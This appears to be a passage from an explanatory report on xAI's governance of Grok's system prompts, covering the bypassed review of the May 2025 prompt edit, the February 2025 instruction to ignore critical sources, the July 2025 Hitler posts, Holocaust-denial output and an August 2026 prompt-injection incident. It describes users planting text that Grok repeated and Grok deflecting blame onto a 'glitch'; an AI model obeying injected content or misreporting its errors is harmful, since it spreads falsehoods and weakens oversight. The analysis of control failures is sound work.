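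Outsiders with access to the same model could do part of this testing using xAI's published prompts, though Willison found in July that the published text did not always match the prompts in use. They can't test the 14 May change because they don't know its actual wording.

The experiment would show what answers each prompt can produce, but not which prompt the bot was using. To find that out, xAI would have to check its deployment log, which records when each version went live. If the log showed that the whole 14 May change had been removed by 14:01 UTC on Thursday, the instruction could not have caused the answer directly, even if it often produced similar answers in the experiment.

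## What did the episode show about xAI's internal controls?

The 14 May change showed that someone could rewrite the instructions of Grok's reply bot without a second person's approval, as xAI admitted. The Holocaust answer suggests a different weakness, because it seems most likely to have come from the approved prompt. If it did, xAI had already accepted the wording that produced it, and a stricter approval rule would not have stopped it.

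### The stages of a prompt change

A company with good control over its prompts has a second person approve each edit, then tests the edit, releases it, logs the release and monitors the results. xAI had a rule for the approval stage, which it called code review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company said this process "was circumvented in this incident".

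| Stage | What xAI's statement establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Someone changed the prompt without authorization | Who it was, and whether they faced any consequences |
| Second approver | A review process existed, and someone got around it | How they did it |
| Test | Nothing | Whether anyone tried out the edit first |
| Release | The edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May | Whether it reached every user at once, and when xAI had fully removed it |
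| Log | xAI had some record of when the change happened | Whether the record identifies the author |
| Monitoring | xAI had automated systems that could miss bad answers | When xAI itself noticed the problem |

xAI's promise to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" implies that until then they could. Software can enforce a review rule by refusing to release an edit until a second person has approved it. At xAI, either the software didn't do this or someone had the power to override it. These faults need different repairs, and xAI hasn't said which it found. The promise also mentions only employees, which leaves it unclear whether the rule binds Musk.

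Even a small test should have caught the South Africa edit. If one answer in ten had brought up "white genocide", the chance of getting 50 normal answers to 50 ordinary questions would have been about 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰), and the real rate was probably higher, given how many users ran into the problem. So probably nobody ran such a test, or whoever made the change ignored the result. The test would probably have missed the Holocaust doubt unless it included a question about the death toll.

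### From the change to the statement

xAI explained the change about 39 hours after it went live. The edit dates from 3:15 a.m. in California on Wednesday, and the statement from 6:08 p.m. on Thursday. (xAI wrote "PST", although California was on daylight time. Read literally, that would make the gap an hour shorter.) Bloomberg Law's report carries a time stamp of 4:50 a.m. UTC on Friday, so the gap can't have been more than 43 hours.

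Outsiders drew attention to Grok's digressions about South Africa. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting them first, on 14 May. Users had also been complaining to Grok, which would apologize and then bring up South Africa again. xAI may have noticed the problem independently, but it has never said so, and Platformer reported that the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

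Grok's digressions stopped within hours, but xAI took a day and a half to explain them, which isn't long for an investigation. The Holocaust answer appeared between the fix and the explanation, and xAI may have missed it even though it was presumably watching Grok closely.

### The February 2025 precedent

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to disregard any source saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In another post, Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

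Babuschkin said that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". He also wrote that "the system is working as it should". That overstates how well xAI's internal controls worked, because an employee had put a politically convenient instruction into a public product without anyone's approval, and xAI removed it only after users read the prompt and objected.

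The 14 May change came only 80 days after Babuschkin's posts of 23 February. In May xAI referred to an "existing" review process, which it may have introduced after the February incident or may have had all along without enforcing it. Either way, the same stage failed twice, and the second failure is harder to excuse because the first had shown the company where the weakness was.

### Suspicion of Musk, and the case for xAI

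xAI left the culprit unnamed both times, and both changes favored views that Musk was known to hold or protected his reputation. This led many people to suspect him. Gizmodo laid out the circumstances in May. On 13 May Musk shared a post about a road lined with white crosses, each of which supposedly stood for a murdered white farmer, and commented, "So many crosses." Users asked Grok whether the claim was true, and it replied that the crosses commemorate farmers of every race. The next day Grok started bringing up "white genocide". The early hour doesn't rule Musk out, because he was on his way to Qatar, where it was 1:15 in the afternoon.

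This is evidence of a motive, but other people at xAI could have shared it. Gizmodo conceded that workers might have seen Grok correcting Musk and tried to bias it in his favor. No one has published direct evidence that Musk made or ordered the change. If he did, calling it "unauthorized" would be odd, since he runs the company.

xAI also had decent reasons not to name anyone. The person would have faced a furious public, possibly over a clumsy mistake. But the company could have protected their identity and still explained how they got around the review, what job they held and whether they kept their access. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether xAI fixed the fault.

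xAI did better on openness. It admitted that its own process had failed, when it could easily have blamed an unspecified bug. It also published its system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic did so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Without the published prompts, outsiders could not have confirmed in May that Grok's approved instructions told it to be "extremely skeptical".

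### Harm from changes that nobody called unauthorized

The next serious incident involved no reported breach of the rules. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI updated Grok's published prompt. NPR quotes an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the evidence supported them. On Tuesday 8 July, the bot praised Hitler. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with supposed "anti-white hate", it named him and, according to Czopek, recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. xAI removed the instruction that day, and the bot stopped giving text answers.

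On 12 July xAI gave a different cause, "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update ran for 16 hours, during which old code made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. The Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces part of the company's statement.

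xAI didn't accuse anyone of evading review this time. It also said that it follows "standard procedures" to evaluate and test changes before releasing them to the bot. If the company followed those procedures in July, they failed to detect that the bot would praise Hitler. If it didn't follow them, then its tests were as easy to skip as its code review had been in May.

The May and July incidents therefore call for different remedies. Someone bypassed a control on 14 May, and software that enforces the review rule could prevent a repeat. xAI's own update caused the July incident, and a second approver would have helped only by foreseeing its effects. Platformer notes that a quiet update also made ChatGPT suddenly sycophantic in April 2025, and nobody described that as sabotage. The Holocaust answer was probably also an unforeseen effect of a company's own change. A reviewer could easily have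 approved "You are extremely skeptical" without imagining that Grok would apply it to the death toll.

### What became of the three promises?

After the 14 May change, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, enforce review of changes to them, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

xAI published the prompts immediately, but the published text soon turned out to be incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending "politically correct" people, one of the lines xAI blamed for the July posts, appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. The old code that xAI described may explain the omission, since text can reach a model without being in the main prompt file. But anyone who checked GitHub before the July posts would have missed one of the instructions that mattered most. Gruber (2025) observed that publishing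 prompts had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May, but that "they don't publish all of them."

As a simple fix, Willison recommended having GitHub update automatically whenever xAI put a new prompt into use. xAI did publish further fixes that July, and by November the Future of Life Institute listed prompts for the reply bot, Grok 3, Grok 4 and other features. Then the updates apparently stopped. On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the last change to the prompts was dated 18 November 2025. xAI had released five new versions of Grok in the meantime, from 4.20 to 4.7, and it's hard to believe it never changed a prompt for any of them. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems, so he evidently no longer counted xAI.

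There is much less evidence about the promise to enforce review. To its credit, xAI doesn't appear to have blamed any later incident on an unreviewed prompt change. But it hasn't published a description of the new checks or let an outsider confirm them. It could describe them in its safety framework. Platformer noted in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for finalizing that document, and the later versions say little about prompts. The *Risk Management Framework* dated 20 August (xAI, 2025) lists system prompts as a safeguard because they instruct the model to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive users. It contains no rule about who may edit the prompts, who must approve an edit or whether xAI will publish the change.

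The version in force from 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) has the same gap. It lists "insider threats" among the dangers its security measures address, and it limits access by employees' roles. The document doesn't mention prompts, though those limits could cover them. It also lists events that may trigger new testing, such as an updated model or a serious incident. Editing a prompt isn't on the list, though xAI could treat a drastic edit as a change that raises the risk.

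These documents mainly concern catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so xAI may well have a prompt policy elsewhere. The omission is still strange, because if the system prompt is a safeguard against weapons development, anyone who can edit it without review can weaken that safeguard.

The tests in the 2025 frameworks wouldn't have helped with Holocaust distortion either. xAI set a limit of 1 in 20 on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on the MASK benchmark, which is a very loose standard. MASK checks whether a model lies under pressure by contradicting its own beliefs, so it wouldn't detect a prompt that makes a model too skeptical of good evidence.

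The monitoring promise is now part of xAI's official policy. The company originally described a "24/7 monitoring team" for bad answers that automated systems missed. In its August 2025 framework, it said it was already monitoring the public's exchanges with Grok and "rapidly responding" to risks. xAI (2025) repeated this in December, and the 2026 version lists alerts based on public comments on X. xAI does not state in any of these documents how many people do the monitoring or how fast they must act.

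The public record doesn't fit well with "rapidly". In November 2025 a Grok post denying the purpose of the Auschwitz gas chambers stayed up for about two days and drew a million views. That is a lot of views for something a dedicated team was supposed to catch, although a single post in French is harder to spot than a flood of strange replies in English.

In August 2026 users got Grok to repeat inflammatory text they had planted in their profiles, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The bot posted false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination, then blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", a term for slipping instructions into material that a model reads. The incident is a further sign that monitoring didn't stop such posts before they spread, though it doesn't show how long xAI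 took to respond. The bot had also been vulnerable to users' posts in July 2025, when xAI said it had rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse.

### The French investigation

Grok's Auschwitz post led to the most serious legal response so far to its statements about the Holocaust. On Monday 17 November 2025 it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and had ventilation suited to that purpose "rather than for mass executions". AFP's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still visible on Wednesday evening. Unlike the May answer, this was outright denial, because it disputed that the Nazis had built the gas chambers to murder people.

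Grok later said that the post was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that the Nazis used the gas chambers to kill more than a million people. AP reported that X added no explanation of its own. When AP tested Grok with questions about Auschwitz that Friday, it answered accurately. As in May, the public had only the bot's own account of the error, and this time xAI hadn't announced any prompt change that might explain it.

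Holocaust denial is a crime in France, where the Gayssot Act of 1990 made it an offense to dispute crimes against humanity. Two organizations, the Human Rights League and SOS Racisme, said they would file complaints under the law. The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an investigation of X opened in July 2025 over alleged manipulation of the platform's algorithm, and said it would analyze how the AI works. The investigation could matter beyond this one post because investigators can demand internal records that xAI has never published.

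The case has since grown to include sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* reported that investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 with Europol's support. They also summoned X employees as witnesses for 20 to 24 April, according to DW. Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April.

On 7 May 2026 the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino, xAI, its holding company and X Corp under formal investigation. If those named ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation. None of this is a conviction, and Musk denied the original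 accusations in July 2025, calling the case "politically motivated".
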